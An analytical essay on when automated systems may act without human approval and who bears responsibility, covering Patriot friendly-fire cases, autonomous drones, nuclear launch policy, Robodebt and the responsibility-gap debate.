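The time available depends mainly on how far away the radar detects the threat and how fast it is moving. Let *R* be the detection range, *r* the closest distance at which an interception still protects the ship, *v* the threat's speed, and *s* the time needed to track it and fly an interceptor out to it. The time left for a person to decide is

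*t* = (*R* − *r*) / *v* − *s*.

A missile flying just above the waves stays below a ship's radar horizon until it is perhaps 27 kilometres away. If the ship must destroy it at least 3 kilometres out, and tracking and interception take 15 seconds, a missile flying at 300 metres per second leaves 24,000 / 300 − 15 = 65 seconds to decide. The table applies the same assumptions to two other threats, with invented but plausible ranges and speeds.

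| Threat | Detected at | Speed | Time to decide | Time for each of ten arriving together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow attack drone | 10 km | 50 m/s | 125 seconds | 12.5 seconds |
| Subsonic missile | 27 km | 300 m/s | 65 seconds | 6.5 seconds |
| Supersonic missile | 27 km | 900 m/s | 12 seconds | about 1 second |

An officer has time to examine one slow drone before approving a shot, but not to approve shots at ten supersonic missiles one at a time. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on air defence, is wary of automation but still thinks that defending against a mass attack by ballistic missiles requires it.

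Even supporters of a ban on machines that target people generally accept automatic fire at missiles. A missile has nobody aboard, cannot surrender, and moves in a way that few other objects do. Holding fire can also lead to far more deaths than firing by mistake. Suppose wrongly firing kills *F* people, wrongly holding fire kills *L*, and the chance that the threat is real is *p*. Firing then leads to fewer deaths on average if *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *L*). Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) on the American Patriot system suggest that missing a real missile could kill thousands of people, and shooting down a friendly aircraft fewer than ten. If *L* is 1,000 and *F* is 10, the crew should fire whenever the chance of a real attack exceeds about 1%.

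### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot can engage missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley, engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but came to rely on it after Patriot engaged Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

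On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found several causes:

- The aircraft's identification system did not respond, probably because of a power failure that the crew could not see.
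- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal.
- Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They fired on the Tornado, killing both airmen. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American investigation found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent.

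Commanders then tried to add a second human check. They put the launchers on standby, so Patriot could stay in automatic mode but not fire until someone made a launcher ready. When radar interference produced a false missile track, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley explains that the interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and hit a US Navy F-18 instead, killing the pilot.

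After that, the US Air Force, which controlled the airspace, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get that permission, so the rule largely ended Patriot's role in the war. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so nobody learned how much harm the rule would have done.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged, eight of them successfully and the ninth probably so. None of the nine was an anti-radiation missile, so this record gave the crew little reason to trust the classification that led them to fire on the Tornado and kill its airmen. An anti-radiation missile also threatens a radar and the soldiers near it, not a city, so two mistaken shots in eleven are harder to tolerate than when a missed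 missile could kill many people. If the missile might kill ten soldiers and an aircraft carries two people, the crew should require at least a 2 / 12, or about 17%, chance that the target is a missile before firing.

The board also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. It thought Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but not skies full of friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

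Hawley doubts that operators can exercise more control just because they are told to. An American general described their work to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are poor at this kind of supervision and that an automated system with a badly trained crew is fully automatic in practice. He wants crews to practise on difficult cases until they know when to distrust the software.

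That would help, but most of what could have saved the Tornado had to be done before the crew's final minute, when there was more time to decide. Someone could have narrowed the missile criteria, loaded the missing codes or routed returning aircraft away from the batteries. The Patriot cases therefore support the view that speed is a reason to limit the task, although they also show that a crew sometimes has longer than its training suggests.

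### Drones that lose their radio link

The pilot of a small attack drone usually sees through its camera and steers it by radio. Jamming often breaks that link near the target, and hills or buildings can block it as the drone descends. Final guidance lets the drone finish the attack without the pilot or the radio link. While the picture is still clear, the pilot marks a target, such as a truck, on the screen. The software stores the truck's appearance, finds it in each new camera image, and steers to keep it in the centre.

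If the pilot marks the truck when the drone is 500 metres away and flying at 25 metres per second, the attack takes 20 seconds. In that time an ambulance could stop beside the truck, or the tracker could switch to a similar vehicle, and the pilot might be unable to intervene. Guided missiles that lock on before launch have much the same weakness, and armies have used them for decades. The pilot still chooses the truck and can decline to mark it on a busy street.

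Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised Ukrainian drones' success rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Those figures come from wartime use rather than a controlled trial, and they don't measure how often the drones hit the wrong target. That July, Auterion, a drone software company, said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract.

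Other drones leave less to the pilot. After Ukraine attacked Russian air bases in June 2025, its security service said that drones that lost their signal had used AI to continue along planned routes to designated targets. The planners had chosen parked bombers at known bases, so people had made much of the decision before the link failed. The same month, Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that it said could search for and select targets by itself. Ukraine is not an impartial source on Russian weapons, but if the description is right, the drone's operators choose only what kind of target it looks for and where.

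A drone's behavior after its tracker loses the truck therefore matters more than whether it has a radio link. If the drone crashes into a field, it has carried out one human decision. If it looks for another truck, it selects a new target that no person has reviewed, so it needs the limits on area and duration that governments have discussed in Geneva.

Jamming does not always force an army to give up control, either. Ukraine and Russia both fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect, so the pilot can watch and steer until impact. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break. An army that says jamming forces it to use autonomous weapons should explain why a fibre would not work for the mission.

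### Nuclear launch

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a nearby submarine may take ten to fifteen minutes. After the military has detected the attack and briefed the president, less than ten minutes may be left to decide. In 2019 the American defence scholars Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that such short warning times might require the United States to automate part of its nuclear response.

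No nuclear power has publicly endorsed that idea. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in making a similar promise that year. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

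Britain and France went further in their 2022 promises than Biden and Xi did in 2024. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) records that the two countries promised human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision. That should include deciding whether a radar signal is an attack. Under the narrower 2024 wording, a president could order retaliation because software wrongly reported incoming missiles, and the order would still count as a human decision.

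AI already helps inform American commanders. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the head of US nuclear forces called AI "integral" to his command's mission because it analyses large streams of data. Daryl Kimball, the association's director, warned that the speed this allows may weaken human oversight of both key decisions and the plans behind them.

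The argument from speed is weakest for nuclear launch because firing by mistake is worse than waiting too long, whereas in missile defence waiting too long is worse. A country whose submarines would survive an attack can wait and still retaliate, while launching in response to a false alarm would start a nuclear war. If starting that war is even 99 times as bad as losing the chance to launch early, a president should be more than 99% sure that an attack is real before launching.

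In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would begin with far more than five. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches. Petrov had time to use knowledge that was not built into the system, though one lucky case does not show how often officers would catch such a mistake.

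Governments can also reverse some nuclear preparations. A government unsure about a warning can send bombers into the air and call them back, but it cannot recall a launched ballistic missile. Bombers can therefore give leaders time to check a warning without committing to an attack.

### The vote on human control

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that these systems will not initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons on their own. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it. Every nuclear weapon state either opposed the resolution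 or abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*). China, which had made its own promise a year earlier, abstained.

Britain, France and the United States thus voted against a principle they had largely accepted. One likely reason is that the resolution commits governments to more than a general promise, since it covers whole command systems and asks them to explain how they keep control. It also calls the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. The United States objected to a separate resolution on military AI because it feared a "global governance regime". The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the American vote on the nuclear text as consistent with that view.

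Governments have made little progress since. Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* reports that a draft at the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty called for human control "at all times", but the next draft removed the words. InDepthNews reported that Russia alone had opposed the language on AI in earlier drafts. The conference ended without an agreed document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*.

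On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control. All nine nuclear-armed countries had boycotted their meeting, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. The promises of 2022 and 2024 are still useful because a government would have to break its promise to automate a launch, but outsiders cannot check how far the warning a president receives depends on software.

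### Suspending an account before anyone reviews it

Suspending a driver's account is urgent if a stranger may be using it to pick up passengers, but the suspension can be reversed. So where the Platform Work Directive does not apply, a ride-hailing company could let software suspend the account at once and have a person review the case within two hours.

The calculation used for missiles also shows why a suspension needs less evidence than a permanent closure. Suppose suspending an honest driver costs him €30 in lost fares, while leaving a stolen account open for two hours costs other people an average of €500. Suspension is worthwhile if the chance of fraud exceeds 30 / 530, or about 6%. Permanently closing an honest driver's account might cost him €6,000 before he found other work, so closure is worthwhile only if the chance of fraud exceeds 6,000 / 6,500, or about 92%. If the chance of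 fraud is 30%, the company should suspend the account but not close it.

A later review can adequately replace prior approval only if it can undo the harm. The company should pay for the fares the driver missed, start the review without waiting for him to complain, and reopen the account automatically if nobody has reviewed it in time. Otherwise a two-hour suspension can become a dismissal because the office is busy. The reviewer also needs fresh evidence, such as a phone call to the driver or a new photograph.

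A benefits office that stops a claimant's rent money cannot undo a resulting eviction. But it rarely has a reason to act within seconds, so it can keep paying while someone checks the case.

### What separates the cases

| Decision | Time for a person | Are people the target? | Can anyone undo it? | How bounded is the setting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing at missiles from a ship at sea | Seconds to about a minute | No | No | Fast objects approaching one ship |
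| Firing Patriots near friendly air bases | About a minute for the Tornado | No, but an aircraft can look like a missile | No | A crowded sky |
| Attacking a marked truck after losing the link | None after the link fails | Usually someone is inside | No | One target, for a few seconds |
| Launching nuclear missiles | Minutes | Millions may die | No | Hardly at all |
| Suspending an account | Seconds, before a passenger gets in | A worker loses income | Mostly, if the company pays | One account, for a few hours |

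The amount of control people want does not correspond to the time available. A president has more time than the ship's crew, yet almost everyone wants the president to decide and would let the ship fire automatically. The account can wait for its review because the action can be reversed, but missile defence, like the president's decision, is irreversible. People accept automatic fire at sea because someone can check beforehand that almost anything matching the target description will be a missile.

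The same check failed in Kuwait, although the weapon was supposed to attack only an object. A rule that allows automatic fire at objects must therefore also account for what else is nearby. Checking beforehand is even harder when people are the intended targets, because a soldier's legal protection can change in the seconds after a drone loses its link.

### Testing what approval costs

Military claims that approval takes too long need records to support them. For each threat, a crew could record when the radar detected it, when a person approved the shot, and the last moment when launching an interceptor could still have worked. If approvals nearly always come before that moment, speed is not a good reason to remove them.

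Crews could work through recorded radar tracks in a simulator, because real battles produce too few mistakes for a good comparison. Suppose an army uses tracks of 360 real missiles and 40 friendly aircraft that the software has mislabelled. With automatic fire, one missile gets through and all 40 aircraft are shot down. When crews must approve each shot, six missiles get through, but the crews save 25 of the aircraft.

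The exercise contains an unrealistic share of mislabelled aircraft, so the army must adjust these results to the war it expects. With the nine missiles and two mislabelled aircraft of 2003, approval would on average let through 0.125 extra missiles and save 1.25 aircraft, or ten aircraft for each extra missile. That is a good trade if the missile would probably land in the desert, but could be a terrible one if it carried nerve gas towards a city.

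The simulator must also include events crews do not expect. Hawley reported that errors like those of 2003 still happened in later tests of Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. For drones, investigators could compare videos of attacks flown by fibre, by radio and with final guidance, and count wrong targets as well as hits.

In November 2026 US Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to report any delay or denial of a request to use anti-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The instruction covers permission to use the equipment, not the approval of individual shots. Even so, recording delays and denials will make every check look like a drawback unless officials also record the times when a check stopped someone from shooting down a friendly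 or civilian aircraft.

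## Who answers for a decision no human made

If an automatic gun shoots down a friendly helicopter before anyone could have approved the shot, the helicopter crew's families will want compensation, an explanation and, if somebody did wrong, punishment. A government can usually pay the families, but deciding whom to punish is much harder. Some philosophers think nobody could fairly be punished for what certain machines do.

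### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that the usual way of dividing blame between owner and manufacturer fails when a machine keeps learning after its sale. If a candle burns down a house, the candle's owner is to blame, because everyone knows candles can start fires. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame. But in one of Matthias's examples, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a child. The manufacturer never programmed it to gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it to.

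The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned. It knows they want to surrender, but it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Together, the two papers support this argument:

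1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if that person had enough control over what caused it.
2. The programmer could not foresee what the machine would do.
3. The commander sent the machine into battle but did not choose this attack.
4. Nobody can meaningfully blame or punish the machine.
5. Nobody else had more control than the programmer and the commander.
6. So there is nobody whom it would be fair to blame.

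Sparrow adds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons would be wrong. His concern is related to the dignity argument but is about who answers for a death afterwards. Matthias was also thinking of lifts and cancer diagnosis. He thought society could not do without learning machines and would have to adapt its morals and laws to them.

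### What the programmer could foresee

Matthias gives two reasons why programmers lose control. A neural network stores what it has learned in many numerical weights, which nobody can read like a list of rules. And a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so its programmer must allow mistakes without knowing what they will be.

But a programmer can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular accident. The robot dog's designers knew it would run around homes with children in them, and they could have limited its speed. Courts treat negligence in much the same way. A driver who speeds past a school is at fault even though he could not have known which child would step into the road. Many AI models also stop learning before release, so the developer can test the same version that customers will use. The lifts Matthias described could not be tested this way because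 they adapt continually to the traffic in their building.

Matthias and Sparrow both accept that a careless manufacturer can be at fault. Their claim that programmers are not responsible is convincing only if the developer tested the machine well and disclosed its limits, and the machine still did something nobody had reason to expect. In that case, Sparrow says, responsibility seems to pass to whoever sent it into battle anyway.

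### What the commander chose

The obvious reply to the argument is that a commander who deploys an unpredictable weapon is responsible for doing so. Armies already treat artillery this way, since the officer who orders fire accepts the risk that a shell will miss its target. Sparrow thinks the comparison fails once a machine chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence but do not determine what it does. He prefers a comparison with child soldiers, who are too independent for a commander to control fully but too young to take the blame.

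That comparison partly supports his critics. In 2012 the International Criminal Court (ICC) convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight. The difficulty of controlling children was no defence. But the court did not convict him of killings the children committed. A court could likewise punish a commander for launching a dangerously unpredictable aircraft without finding her guilty of murdering the soldiers it bombed.

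This difference is the best answer to the reply. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, which is a serious wrong but not the same as killing someone on purpose. Suppose tests show that the aircraft attacks surrendering soldiers on one mission in 20. A commander who uses it anyway is reckless. If the rate is one in 100,000, she may have done nothing wrong. In both cases, no person has murdered the soldiers who die, even though the same attack would have been murder if a pilot had carried it out.

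It is not obvious that the aircraft's attack leaves a gap in responsibility. When the brakes fail on a well-maintained lorry and someone dies, people treat the death as an accident, and Matthias accepts that society shares the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance. If the aircraft's software has no more moral understanding than a brake, then its attack was also an accident, however deliberate it looked. Sparrow allows for accidents in war but objects to weapons whose nature makes it typically impossible to hold anyone responsible. Yet if an aircraft often attacks people who are surrendering, any commander who keeps using it is plainly reckless, and so to blame. Nobody would be to blame only where an aircraft almost never makes such attacks, and those deaths would be few.

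The gap is therefore narrower than Sparrow suggests, but a large enough fleet could widen it again. A government that flies 500,000 missions with the safer aircraft should expect about five such attacks, even if no individual commander took an unreasonable risk. The officials who approved the fleet took that risk knowingly and should have to defend it. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke similarly looks for responsibility in the whole military chain of command. But each person's share may be too small to punish.

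Blaming the machine does not help. Sparrow argues that punishment requires something that can suffer in a way that could move people to sympathy or remorse. Companies do not suffer either, but a court fine costs their owners money and gives their managers a reason to change. Deleting the aircraft's software might prevent another attack, but it would put pressure only on the army that has to replace it.

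### What the law offers

International law can hold a state responsible without finding a guilty individual. Under the First Additional Protocol, a government is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and may owe compensation for breaches of the law. It could not avoid that responsibility by saying that a drone made the decision. But somebody still has to show a breach, and families can rarely sue a foreign government. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed by the warship Vincennes, but it did not admit liability.

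A court can convict a commander for ordering an unlawful attack, or for failing to prevent or punish her subordinates' crimes. For the second charge, the ICC's statute requires that she knew about the crimes or, in the circumstances, should have known. That standard is fairly helpful to prosecutors, but it applies only when a subordinate commits a crime, and a drone cannot commit one. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* explains that the legal scholar Neha Jain has examined which other doctrines might close this gap.

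If the commander launched the drone herself, ICC prosecutors generally have to prove that she meant to hit civilians or knew that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have held that knowing of a mere risk is not enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, however, held in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Criminal blame is therefore hardest to establish against a commander who knew that a weapon might kill civilians but neither wanted nor expected it to, especially if the weapon had done well in tests.

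Employers find it harder to avoid responsibility, because most claims against them do not depend on anyone's intentions. If software dismisses a worker, her employer has dismissed her and must defend the dismissal under employment law. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot on its website was responsible for the wrong advice it gave a passenger. Since 1969, British employers have also been liable to workers injured by defective equipment, even when the manufacturer was at fault.

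New European product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They will help someone injured by a warehouse robot, but not someone who only loses income because software dismissed her. She will still have to claim against her employer.

### How Robodebt worked

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used automated calculations to claim money back from people who had received welfare benefits. Officials had previously used tax records to choose about 20,000 suspicious files a year, which staff then reviewed by hand. By late 2016 the new system was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal.

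The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the system took a person's income for the year from tax records, divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average, and compared that average with what she had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, she had to show that she had not under-reported her income, or the department demanded money back.

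Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight over the year, so she appears to have hidden A$500 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a rule invented for this example), the system calculates a debt of 13 × A$200 = A$2,600. She owes nothing, but to prove it she might need payslips from years earlier, because the scheme went back to 2010–11. An official could have found the mistake by phoning her old employer, but the scheme left the checking to her.

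According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some people told the court they had considered suicide. One mother said her son had killed himself after the government demanded money he did not owe.

The government cancelled the debts, promised to refund everything it had recovered through averaging, and paid A$112 million to settle a class action. The claimants' lawyers appealed against that settlement after more evidence emerged. On 23 June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily (2026) put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

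### Whom the inquiries blamed

In 2021 the Federal Court called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration". The judge thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, yet the proposal ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. In a sealed chapter, the commission referred six people to the anti-corruption body. According to Canberra Daily, one was Scott Morrison, the minister responsible in 2015 and later prime minister, whom the commission accused of knowingly allowing the cabinet to be misled.

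In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. It could not punish those who had already left.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in March 2026 that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials in another department while they were preparing the 2015 proposal. Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017 and wrongly concluded that it was lawful. The commission cleared Morrison and the other three officials. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because a criminal court could not use their key admissions and the remaining evidence was too weak.

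Robodebt counts against the idea that automation by itself leaves nobody to blame. Anyone who thought about people with irregular jobs could have foreseen what the formula would do, and lawyers had warned about it. But Robodebt does not test Matthias's claim about learning machines, because the formula did not learn. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* noted that Robodebt was not technically an AI system. A learning system might have given officials a better excuse, because it would have had no single rule for the lawyers to object to.

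The case also shows how hard it can be to hold individuals responsible even when there is no philosophical gap. The inquiries took years and needed powers that an ordinary claimant lacks. Taxpayers funded the compensation. The corruption findings concerned deceiving other officials, not demanding money from people who did not owe it. If Withnell and Wilson had been honest but careless, they would probably have escaped those findings.

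### When the nearest person takes the blame

Putting a person in charge of each decision does not necessarily solve the problem, because it can give an organisation someone to blame. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident in a way that protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish studied the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. She found that people concentrated on the operators' mistakes in both cases, although the design of the systems had made it hard for the operators to understand what was happening.

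She also discussed a self-driving Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 as Herzberg pushed her bicycle across a road. American safety investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had arranged for the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be disabled whenever Uber's own software was driving. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. The investigators faulted her, Uber's safety practices and Arizona's weak supervision of such tests. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

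Vasquez deserved some of the blame, because watching the road was her job. But the criminal case is open to objection because it stopped with her, although Uber had more control over the design and had relied on one person to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving. Many people may judge such cases the same way. In a 2020 experiment by Edmond Awad and colleagues, participants blamed a human driver more than an automated car when the two shared control and both made mistakes.

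A reviewer with thirty seconds per case and no authority to reopen accounts is in a worse position than Vasquez, who could at least have braked. If the company can say that the reviewer approved a wrongful closure, an investigator may never ask who set the thirty-second limit. Sparrow saw a similar problem with fighter pilots who rely on a computer to label aircraft as friendly or hostile. If the label is wrong, it is doubtful that the pilot should be blamed for shooting. A human who is only nominally in control can therefore make accountability worse by turning a question about the system into one about an employee's carelessness.

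It would be fairer to make a senior manager responsible for the system before anyone uses it. She would sign a statement of its expected errors and have the power to switch it off. Punishing her for a mistake she could not have prevented would only make a scapegoat of someone more senior. But it would be fair to require her to explain what happened, and her company could pay for the harm without proof that she was at fault.

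### Comparing cases with and without an approver

Well-known cases do not show a simple pattern. One is the 2015 American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people and involved no autonomous weapon.

| Case | Human role | Who took the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | The captain authorised the shot | The Navy punished nobody, and the United States paid families |
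| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | The crew fired on the software's classification | The American investigation found no negligence |
| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | People chose and attacked the target | The military disciplined 16 people and prosecuted none |
| Uber test car, 2018 | An operator could brake | Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber |
| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | Often nobody checked the averaged debt | The state paid, and inquiries blamed senior officials |

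Only the person sitting in the car was convicted of a crime. That fits Elish's account, but operators do not always become scapegoats, since the Patriot crew escaped blame. Even when a human makes the decision, there may be no prosecution, as in Kunduz. In Robodebt there was often no clerk to blame for a wrong debt, which may have helped investigators focus on the people who designed and defended the scheme.

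Five famous cases cannot settle the matter, but researchers could collect court judgments and official inquiries into serious harm from automated systems. For each decision, they could record whether a person approved it, what that person knew and could change, and whom the court or inquiry blamed. If Elish is right, people who approved decisions with little time or authority will often be blamed more than the managers who set those limits. If Matthias and Sparrow are right, there should be cases in which investigators have full records, the machine did something that would be a crime if a person did it, and nobody was even careless.

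An experiment could separate the effect of having a human approver from other differences between cases. Mock jurors would read about the same wrongful dismissal, but in half the versions an employee would have had four seconds to approve it. If jurors held the company less responsible in those versions, the employee's approval would be protecting the company without having protected the worker. Researchers would still need to study real cases, because jurors and judges hear far more evidence than a short story contains. Regulators would also have to collect details of the many claims that companies settle privately. Otherwise, researchers would see mainly the disputes that companies chose to fight.
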